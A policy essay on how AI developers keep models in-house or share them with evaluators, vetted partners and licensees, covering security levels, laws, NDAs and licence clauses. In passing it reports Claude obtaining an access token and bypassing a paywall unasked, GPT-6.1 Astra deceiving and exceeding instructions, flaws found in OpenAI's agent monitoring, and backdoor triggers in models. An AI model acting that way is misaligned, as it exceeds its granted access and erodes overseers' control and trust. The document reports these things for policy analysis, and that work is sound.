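Keeping a model in-house does little good if someone steals it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known scale for protection. It has five security levels, each defined as the protection needed to stop a particular kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough budget for one attack |
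|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber agencies in their routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | Up to $1 billion |

A developer should choose the security level by asking who would want to steal the model. A hospital's readmission model might need SL2 or SL3, mainly to protect the patients whose records are in its training data. A model that can break into well-defended networks would interest foreign intelligence services, so SL3 would not be enough.

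RAND advises developers to keep the weights on a few tightly controlled systems and reduce the number of people who can reach them. Most employees need only the model's answers, so the developer can give them an internal version of hosted access and let very few people read the weight files. Code, training records and staff accounts also need protection, because a thief can use them to reach the weights. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* therefore proposes that developers secure the whole development environment against insiders and outsiders, and test their defences regularly.

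Security has to be ready before training, because developers save copies of the weights during training. Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz reported Amodei's statement that no security incident had prompted the delay, but he also wrote that the next generation needed a higher standard than Anthropic had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

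### Limiting and recording staff use

A developer also has to decide which employees may use the model and for what. In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic, for example, will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow a cycle in which each model speeds up the development of the next.

Amodei suggests the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland (2026) estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group.

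| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months |
| 14-day wait, for every new model | About 2 weeks |
| One six-week delay to a training run | 2–3 days, until dangerous capabilities in general |

The six-week delay has a small effect because other research continues and the delay happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model. The estimates have wide margins of error, and the one for the longer wait also rests on the generous assumption that developers apply it to every small improvement.

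Limiting what an in-house model may be used for is hard to enforce, because the same work can serve several purposes. Amodei mentions that AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data. An engineer could use such code to remove hazardous biology from the data or to make the next model smarter. The developer therefore needs written rules for borderline projects and someone outside the research team to apply them.

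It also needs logs of who used the model, for which project, and what the model did with any tools it controlled. Someone has to examine these logs, and the monitoring itself needs testing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account of a three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

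Internal use tends to grow in small steps. A few researchers test the model in isolation, a department adopts it for coding, and soon automated agents are running it with access to live systems. A developer should review the risks before each step, not only before release. The review before agents get access to live systems matters most, because a mistake can then do damage before anyone reads the log.

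### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers internal use explicitly. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they:

- protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders;
- review risks and safeguards before they use a model extensively inside the company;
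- assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the incident shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, the developer must report it, even if no customer has ever used the model.

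SB 53 leaves much to the developer. It doesn't set a security level. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require them to run any particular test. The developer has to publish a report on a model's abilities and risks only when it makes the model available to others.

The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that developers place on the European market. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, exclude a developer's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model used only for research may therefore fall outside the Act, but the Act may still apply if the developer secretly uses the model to help run a service for European customers.

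The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to protect a model's weights, including from insiders, from before release until the weights are published or securely deleted. Models less capable than one that anyone can already download are exempt from this requirement. The code ties its full report on a model's risks to placing the model on the market, so it gives outsiders little information about a model that stays in-house.

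Amodei goes further in the passages Lifland quotes. He proposes requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and letting the government block either step if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

### The costs of keeping a model in-house

When a company keeps a model in-house, outsiders cannot check it or use it in their own work. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum essay from mid-2026, argues that being unable to use such models will become a bigger loss. Safety researchers outside the large companies may get the best models late or never. Those who do get access may face stricter safeguards and usage limits than employees do, and may not be able to fine-tune the models.

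The essay adapts figures from an AI Futures forecast to show why a fixed delay could become more harmful. In June 2028, the best internal model would make software research 2.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a model three months older would make it twice as fast. By May 2029, the figures would be 1,700 times and 84 times. The insiders' advantage would grow from 1.4 times to about 20 times, even though outsiders would still be three months behind.

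These are guesses about a very fast takeoff, and the essay concedes that they probably exaggerate the gap, because many outsiders do work that AI speeds up less. It also said the models of mid-2026 might be the last that companies sold widely, and later put the chance of this at perhaps 10%. One reader objected that AI companies need to sell better models to keep their revenue growing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

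There is already some evidence that insiders have an advantage. In March 2026, while the public had no access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much the model increased their output. The median answer was fourfold, according to The Decoder. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

Internal use also carries risks, because employees' tools may have access to company systems and the internet. During an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude requested an access token and got around a paywall to collect vote totals from Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude did not access any individual voter's records. The harm was small, but it affected an organisation outside the company, even though the work was not part of a release.

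Developers assess these risks themselves, and their assessments can be weak. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that the report relied on a staff survey too small and coarse to show much about overall risk. METR then reviewed the August report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and a lot of unpublished data, without which METR would have had much less evidence to assess.

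### Letting evaluators inside

A developer can answer some of these objections by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models was still limited.

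METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to say that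 redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. That check would have been especially useful to outsiders, because companies often cite their safety spending.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on this kind of private judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator cannot simply certify that a company meets a standard. Other experts need to see and debate the evidence before good standards can exist. This is a strong objection to treating an evaluator's approval as proof of safety, but a weaker one to admitting evaluators at all, since without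 METR the public would have had only Anthropic's own account.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

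Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Each assessor gets only what OpenAI considers necessary for an agreed project, so the assessor may miss problems that neither side thought to look for.

Evaluators also depend on companies' goodwill. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One of its team members had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Every evaluator with access is another target for thieves. In its August security update, METR (2026) reported that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and in May attackers had probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information.

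A developer that wants people to trust such an assessment should settle the redaction rules before the work starts and let the evaluator choose some of the questions. It could also give the full report to a government agency, so that someone besides the developer and its chosen evaluator can examine the evidence.

### Releasing a small analog

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, propose giving outsiders a small substitute for a company's large model to study. The company would train this analog on the same data as the large model, then train it further to imitate the large model's answers. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, and anyone could download it under a permissive licence. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an eight-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of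 training a frontier model.

The proposal relies on safety methods working on both models. Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments with steering vectors, adjustments to a model's internal activations that change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour in several models. They found a vector that suppressed this behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, then converted the vector for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion. The trigger's success rate in the larger models fell from about 100% to below 5%.

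The larger models in that experiment were only three to six times the size of the small one. In another study the ratio was at most eight, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. An analog may also be too weak to show the behaviour that matters most. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults involved deception and exceeding its instructions, and a much smaller model might not manage long tasks well enough to reveal them.

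As written, the proposal would not help with models kept in-house. It requires a company to publish an analog one to three months after releasing the large model, so a company that never released the large model would not have to publish one. Lawmakers could instead make the duty begin when a company starts using the model extensively in-house, the point at which SB 53 already calls for a review.

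Some developers could not publish an analog even then. If a model has to stay in-house because it was trained on patient records, a small model trained on the same records may reveal them too. Analogs are more suitable when the developer is holding a model back for commercial reasons or because its safeguards are unfinished, provided the small version passes the worst-case tests for open weights.

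## Sharing a model with vetted partners under NDA

A small analog may be too weak to show the behaviour researchers want to study, and a company defending its network wants the strongest model it can get. A developer can give them the full model without a general release by choosing recipients individually and binding each one by contract. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. OpenAI had withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, and wanted outside evidence before deciding whether to publish it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises OpenAI's contract with its partners. Anthropic and OpenAI now run much larger programmes for cybersecurity and biology, mostly on standard terms.

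### Choosing partners

Some partners help the developer understand its model, and OpenAI chose four to do this for GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether people believe disinformation written by language models, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists could misuse GPT-2. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether statistical methods could detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model.

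Two of these projects needed expertise that an AI company is unlikely to have. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane drew on 42 interviews, held between 2019 and 2021, with members of the AI research community. One interviewee said that disinformation experts knew how people might use a language model to topple governments in East Africa, but AI researchers had no idea. A developer looking for research partners should therefore start with the questions its own staff cannot answer.

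Other partners use the model to protect themselves or their customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. For partners like these, the developer should ask how many people depend on the partner's software and whether the partner has the staff to fix what the model finds.

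### Checking identity and institution

Anthropic has since replaced invitations with applications. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists apply through separate verification programmes. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit some work in these fields.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access.

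| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Most users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
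| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

An individual applicant shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. A firm that wants Red Team Access must then show that it does red-team work. An established firm can do this with one independent credential, such as full membership of FIRST, an international forum of security response teams. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent document such as a client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

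Applicants also have to attest to their own security. For Defense Access, they must currently use multi-factor login and replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic's software can enforce the rule on keys, but Anthropic is less able to verify that a firm did its background checks.

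Identity checks can confirm that a laboratory exists and that the applicant works there, but they can't predict what one of its employees will do next year. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* addresses this with questions about the institution's internal controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The research must also fit the institution's mission, so a marketing firm's request to work on viruses should stand out.

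### Agreeing the research purpose

The GPT-2 contract listed each partner's approved uses in a separate exhibit. Defining these uses precisely helps the developer recognise misuse, but it can also stop researchers from pursuing unexpected findings. For example, a group approved to study bias might need new permission to investigate if it noticed that the model was revealing personal details.

OpenAI's biology programme defines purposes more broadly. The institution describes its work in the application, and approved uses can range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. Anthropic mainly distinguishes a security team's work on its own systems from work for customers, which needs separate approval. Under one type of approval, customers may receive finished results that the vetted firm's staff have reviewed, but may not send questions to the model or see its raw answers. Without this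 rule, a vetted firm could resell access to people Anthropic had never checked.

For a research project, the parties should write down the main question, allow closely related follow-up work, and agree how quickly the developer must answer a request to add something new.

### Choosing what the partner receives

The partner can receive a copy of the weights, use the model through an interface, or work in a secure environment. OpenAI gave its GPT-2 partners a copy, a secure interface for generating text from the larger versions, or both. The right choice depends on the research. Researchers testing whether readers believe the model's articles need only the articles, while those studying fine-tuned versions need the weights or a fine-tuning service.

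The risk of a leak grows with the number of partners that hold a copy of the model. If each partner's copy has a 1% chance of leaking per year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, with four partners. With 200, it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A developer with more than a few partners should therefore host the model itself unless a project clearly requires a copy.

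Hosting also takes less trust and less administration. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that four months after the company opened a test version of its interface to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, more than 15 universities were using it. Some senior academics at these universities were each overseeing ten projects. Researchers measured GPT-3's mathematical ability, truthfulness and bias against Muslims without having the weights.

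The interface did not let researchers inspect or directly edit GPT-3's internals, search its training data or compare versions from different stages of training. Researchers also had quotas, and one described a student having to choose which experiments to run before the monthly allowance ran out. Another group, which had free access, used the model so much that for a couple of weeks it ranked as OpenAI's third-biggest customer, and OpenAI had to talk to the group about the cost.

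A secure environment can allow deeper study without giving away a copy of the model. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) describes a proposal for researchers to write their code using a mock model and mock data. The developer then runs the code on the real system and returns the results. Researchers can also work at a terminal on the developer's premises. Both arrangements are slower than having the weights, because researchers cannot test an idea whenever they like, and the first lets the developer see every test before it runs.

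Harrington and Vermeulen also warn that a developer's research interface might run a slightly different model from the one it sells. Partners who want to know how safe a public product is should test that product as well.

### The GPT-2 agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI called its contract a Software Access Agreement. It restricted the partner much as an NDA would, by barring it from passing the model to anyone else or publishing without approval.

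| Clause | What it protects | What it costs a university |
|---|---|---|
| Free licence for internal research on language processing, which the partner may not transfer or sublicense | Keeps the model with people OpenAI has approved | Colleagues at other universities need their own agreements |
| Approved uses set for each partner; no commercial use, and no publishing of derivative works without permission | Ties access to a stated purpose | New questions need permission, and other scientists may be unable to check a fine-tuned version |
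| An update every four weeks and a written report at the end | Gives OpenAI early warning of dangerous findings | Staff time, and early disclosure of ideas to a company with its own researchers |
| Manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before submission; approval required, which OpenAI may refuse only on safety grounds | Keeps instructions for misuse out of print | Missed conference deadlines, or a paper that never appears |
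| OpenAI's liability significantly limited, the partner's unlimited | Protects OpenAI from claims and gives the partner a reason to be careful | A risk that the university's lawyers or insurers may refuse |
| Automatic end after the evaluation period; earlier end by either side on 30 days' notice, or for a serious breach not corrected within 30 days | Stops access from continuing indefinitely | A doctoral student may lose the subject of a thesis halfway through |

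The partner also had to credit OpenAI in its publications. In return, OpenAI guaranteed only that it had the rights to the model.

Unlimited liability is the hardest of these terms to justify. If someone stole a student's laptop with the weights on it, the university could face a claim of any size over a project that earned it nothing. Capping liability at the university's insurance cover would give it almost as much reason to guard its copy, since few universities could pay more. OpenAI's biology terms are somewhat narrower. The customer has to cover third parties' claims that arise when its access is used in breach of the terms, and government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to this.

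The published summary has no security standard, right of inspection or duty to delete the model. A developer using the agreement as a template should add all three, and require written confirmation that the partner has deleted its copies and backups.

### Monitoring use and ending access

Under the 2019 agreement, OpenAI relied largely on what its partners reported. A developer that hosts the model itself can monitor its use directly. Anthropic, for example, keeps Mythos users' questions and the model's answers for 30 days by default, and its staff can review activity that automated monitoring flags.

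Data retention is awkward for a bank using the model to find holes in its own defences, because the records describe those holes. Some customers are exempt from retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the records on infrastructure they control, with automated monitoring there. Even complete logs cover only what happens on the system, not whether an employee later used an answer in a real attack, so the partner still needs a duty to report problems. OpenAI's biology terms require notice within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

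Hosts can also end access much faster than the 2019 agreement allowed. OpenAI may suspend or terminate a biology customer's access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for the safety or integrity of its services or business. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit on Red Team users, all its workspaces automatically lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

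Immediate suspension makes sense when someone may have stolen a password. It is harder to defend in a disagreement about research, because a partner that can lose access without notice may soften its criticism. A contract could allow immediate suspension for security reasons, followed by a written explanation and a quick appeal, and keep the 30 days' notice for everything else.

### What the GPT-2 partners found

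The best-known result came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell, who showed readers articles produced with GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that 72% of one group judged these credible, compared with 83% who said the same of real *New York Times* articles. To imitate a disinformation campaign, a person had generated the samples and picked which ones to show, so the 72% reflects the combined work of a person and the model. Unselected text would probably have been less convincing.

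Cornell also found that each increase in the model's size made less difference to whether people could recognise its text as artificial. This supported publishing the largest version, because it suggested that a propagandist would gain little from it over the smaller versions already public.

Middlebury's researchers told OpenAI how extremists might use GPT-2 and how others might detect it. The Oregon and Texas projects were still running when OpenAI published the largest version in November 2019.

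The Texas project addressed the unreliability of detectors for machine-written text. OpenAI's research suggested that the detectors of the time were right in roughly 90% to 95% of cases, and did worse once someone had fine-tuned the model. If 1% of a million posts came from a language model, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would catch 9,500 artificial posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. OpenAI thought a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

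The partners' influence on OpenAI's decision is unclear. OpenAI wrote in August that results like Cornell's made it more cautious, and that a partner's findings could still change its plan to publish the largest version. In November it published as planned. Solaiman and colleagues list the partnerships and minimal evidence of misuse among several reasons for their confidence. Four partners was also a small number given how many questions were open. According to Shevlane, a member of OpenAI's policy team had warned a colleague in April 2019 that the company was nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions.

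### The power to block a paper

OpenAI made a real concession when it limited its veto to safety grounds, because it gave up the right to block a paper for being embarrassing or useful to a competitor. It still has a lot of power under the published terms. The partner needs written approval, but the summary sets no deadline for OpenAI's reply, so OpenAI could hold up a paper by not answering. The summary also doesn't name anyone to settle disputes about what counts as a safety ground. The most useful papers are the most likely to cause such disputes, since a detailed study of how extremists could misuse a model warns people about the risk but also shows extremists what to do.

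A fairer clause would treat silence after 30 days as approval, require reasons in writing, and allow the developer to remove specific passages before it blocks a whole paper. An outside expert could decide disputes. The partner should also be free to say that the developer removed something, as Apollo can under its 2026 agreement with OpenAI.

OpenAI's biology terms have no section on publication. The users they cover are mostly doing their own science with the model, and it would be hard to justify letting OpenAI veto the publication of a university's cancer research because the researchers had used its model.

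### Favouritism and delay

Well-known institutions are easier to check and have more to lose, so developers have some reason to prefer them. Personal contacts seem to help too. Shevlane saw one researcher complain on Twitter that everyone else seemed to have access to GPT-3, then thank OpenAI's chief technology officer the next day for access. Shevlane got access after asking an employee for an interview. Longpre and colleagues, cited by Harrington and Vermeulen, reported a strong impression in 2024 that knowing OpenAI employees improved a researcher's chances.

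Harrington and Vermeulen studied six developers that year and concluded that the developers could favour research that suited their priorities or threatened their business less. OpenAI acknowledged that its outside testers for GPT-4 were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain. It later recruited more widely.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and suggests that security companies without access may be unable to match the products of those that have it. Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Secrecy may protect partners from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the selection. In biology, OpenAI's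 *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

Most of this evidence is impressions and individual cases. Acceptance rates by country and type of institution would show much more, and a developer could publish them without naming anyone. Anthropic's separate route for small testing firms is a sensible improvement, because it lets them offer evidence of their work in place of a prestigious membership.

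Negotiation was slow in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues describe extensive talks with prospective partners, some of whom never signed. By 2024, Anthropic was reviewing applications for subsidised research access about every four weeks, and OpenAI took four to six weeks. Defense Access takes only two days, but applicants give up bargaining power for that speed. A university could negotiate with OpenAI over GPT-2, whereas a biology customer accepts standard terms. OpenAI can change those terms by posting a new version online, which applies from then on.

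Delays in setting up a programme also affect legitimate users. While Anthropic was arranging access for life scientists with the US government, its Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. Researchers in those fields had to use the less capable Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

### When the developer says no

Vetted access is voluntary, so a developer can refuse it or offer too little to be useful. Rowan Zellers, who led a project on artificial news at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his team a demonstration of the second- or third-largest version of GPT-2, without the weights or any control over how the model chose its words. The team decided it could not do its research that way and built its own model, Grover. Graduate students at Brown University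 failed to get access to GPT-2 and published a replica that anyone could download.

Shevlane concludes that limited research access helped undermine OpenAI's gradual release. A developer that is too strict with legitimate researchers can therefore speed up the spread of the technology it is trying to contain. Universities can't afford to respond to today's leading models in the same way. They are more likely to study an open-weight model instead, so the developer learns less about its own model.

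Governments have also had trouble getting access to models before release. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all released new models without first giving access to the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it then was. Developers reportedly feared setting a precedent for other countries and wanted to know more about how the institute would run its tests. Google and Anthropic later allowed some testing before release. *Beyond the Binary* points to the underlying difficulty that outsiders cannot verify whether a company follows its own safety framework.

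### Legal protection for outside testers

An approved partner has written permission for its tests. Other researchers may have to break a developer's terms of use, because the obvious way to test a safeguard is to ask for something forbidden, which makes them look like attackers to the developer. A study by Longpre and colleagues reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund after their owners tested whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted works.

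Testers in the United States also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and lets companies sue over it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to use a database do not break this law merely by doing so for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest that, by the same reasoning, a tester who sends forbidden questions through a valid account arguably breaches only the contract. But they consider the law unclear enough to discourage research. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Act, but companies can still sue.

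A company can remove much of this risk by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Of the six developers in the 2024 study, only OpenAI and Anthropic had an explicit one. These covered security research, so someone testing a model for racist answers could not be sure of being protected.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that researchers register their plans in advance, so that the developer could compare suspicious activity with the plan before closing an account. Registration requires less of researchers than vetting does, because it protects them from a mistaken ban without giving them extra access. At a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, several companies instead supplied test versions of their models that would not ban people for inappropriate prompts, and participants used them on secure laptops.

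Under Anthropic's current programme, individuals who independently look for software flaws can qualify for Defense Access and should then have fewer requests blocked. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't help a researcher testing whether Claude would assist someone in making a biological weapon.

Partners also need protection, because a contract that permits testing may still leave them open to a legal claim if a test goes wrong. The agreement should include a promise not to sue over good-faith work within the approved plan. The GPT-2 agreement, as summarised, has no such promise and makes the partner's liability unlimited.

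### Who should do the vetting

The developer knows its model best and, if it hosts the model, can cut off a user within minutes. It also has a conflict of interest, because it may gain from approving paying customers and rejecting critics. Axios notes that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their most capable models while limiting who can misuse them.

A third party could choose the partners instead of the developer. PhysioNet already does this for medical data by controlling researchers' access to hospital records it did not create. The closest example for AI models is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, through which the US National Science Foundation gives American researchers computing time and credits that companies have donated. Donors can still restrict the research. Anthropic's credits were not for research on model safety, while OpenAI gave $1.25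 million in credits for work that included safety and social impact. A third party can make selection fairer, but it can hand out only what the developer has agreed to supply.

Regulators could require developers to give vetted partners access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* compares three ways to decide which systems need restricted access. Developers can decide quickly, but no one independent checks their decisions. Thresholds set in law have authority but are slow and coarse. The paper therefore favours an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, with an international organisation to set common standards. Its criteria grade AI systems by capability, autonomy, field of use and safety record. They don't include a way to tell genuine security researchers from impostors, so the body would also need a procedure for checking applicants. A national institute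 might also favour its own country's researchers.

The work is probably best divided among a shared third party, developers and regulators. The third party could check an applicant's identity, institution and security once for several developers. At present, an approval from Anthropic does not carry over between two accounts of the same organisation. The third party could also hear appeals and settle disputes about publication. Each developer would still decide which uses of its model are safe and suspend access in an emergency. Regulators could set minimum rules and review the few applications where misuse might endanger many people, as the US government already does with Anthropic's Specialized Access.

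A vetting service shared between companies would attract impostors, because one false identity could get them into several programmes. Developers should therefore repeat the most important checks themselves before giving anyone access to their most dangerous models.

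## Writing a research-use licence

Vetting partners one by one is practical for a few hundred organisations, but thousands of research groups may want the same model. The developer can offer them all the same licence and let them download the weights. It cannot watch what they do with their copies, so the licence has to cover in advance the questions that a vetted partner could ask the developer directly.

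Meta wrote standard terms in 2022 for OPT, a family of language models. Anyone could download the smaller models, but Meta gave the weights of the largest, OPT-175B, only to researchers in academia, government, civil society or industry whose requests it had approved. Meta chose a non-commercial licence to maintain integrity and prevent misuse, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. But a ban on commercial use can miss harmful uses, such as a harassment campaign that earns nothing, and block harmless ones, such as a company's customer-service tool. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) also bans particular uses, including military work, surveillance and biometric processing.

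### What each clause is for

The first clause of a licence usually sets out who may accept it. Meta lets people accept for themselves, or for an employer if they have the authority to bind it. EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement*, for the protein model ESM-3, lets someone accept for an organisation only if the organisation is non-commercial, such as a university or government body. A doctoral student usually can't sign for a university, so if the student clicks "accept", the developer may have a promise from the student alone.

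The purpose clause limits what these people may do. Meta permits only "non-commercial research" but defines neither word, so a university that analyses data for a paying company has to guess whether it qualifies. A developer can define "non-commercial" by the user, by the activity or by both. Checking whether the user is a company is easy, but that test excludes a drug company's scientist doing basic research for publication and admits a university doing secret contract work for the same company. A test based on the activity gives better results in both cases, but someone has to judge what the work is for. Liquid AI's *LFM License* adapts the permissive Apache 2.0 licence by making the permissions depend on a limit on commercial use, instead of restricting use to research.

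A redistribution clause controls whether users may pass on copies of the model. A ban lets the developer keep a list of every user, but a laboratory that wants to check a published result then has to apply for its own copy.

Licences usually cover fine-tuned versions of a model, because otherwise a user could avoid the restrictions by adjusting a few weights and calling the result a new model. Some also cover distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's outputs so that it performs similarly. The distilled model may contain none of the original weights, so the developer relies more on the user's promise than on any rights in the weights.

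Limits on outputs can also protect the developer's business. Users of Google DeepMind's free AlphaFold Server may not train similar structure-prediction models on its results. According to EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, they also may not use the results in docking or screening tools, which drug researchers use to find molecules that bind to a protein. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* does let people train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama".

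A flow-down clause requires a recipient to impose the same restrictions on anyone it passes the model to. Without one, the second recipient may not have agreed to any restrictions. BigCode, a research project on models that write code, lets people share its models under any agreement that includes its use restrictions or similar ones with the same purpose, so a company can fit the restrictions into its ordinary customer contract. But because the restrictions only have to be similar, each company in the chain can weaken them a little.

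Research licences usually let scientists publish without the developer's approval, but may attach conditions to the model's outputs. If a table of predictions has to carry the developer's terms, the researcher may be unable to publish it in a journal that requires open data.

Finally, a termination clause ends the user's permission, and a deletion clause requires the user to destroy their copy. Meta's OPT licence ends automatically after any breach but does not expressly require the user to delete anything. Automatic termination can also be too harsh, since a university that forgot an attribution notice would lose its rights without anyone noticing.

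### The texts compared

Meta used almost the same terms for its next research model in the *LLaMA License Agreement*, with a longer clause on export controls. The table compares these terms with the main terms for AlphaFold 3's weights, listed on Google DeepMind's access form, and with two licences that allow commercial use. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2)'s *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) is the strictest of three related licences. BigCode's OpenRAIL-M is a behavioural-use licence, like BLOOM's.

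| Clause | OPT-175B and LLaMA | AlphaFold 3 weights | ImpACT, high risk | BigCode OpenRAIL-M |
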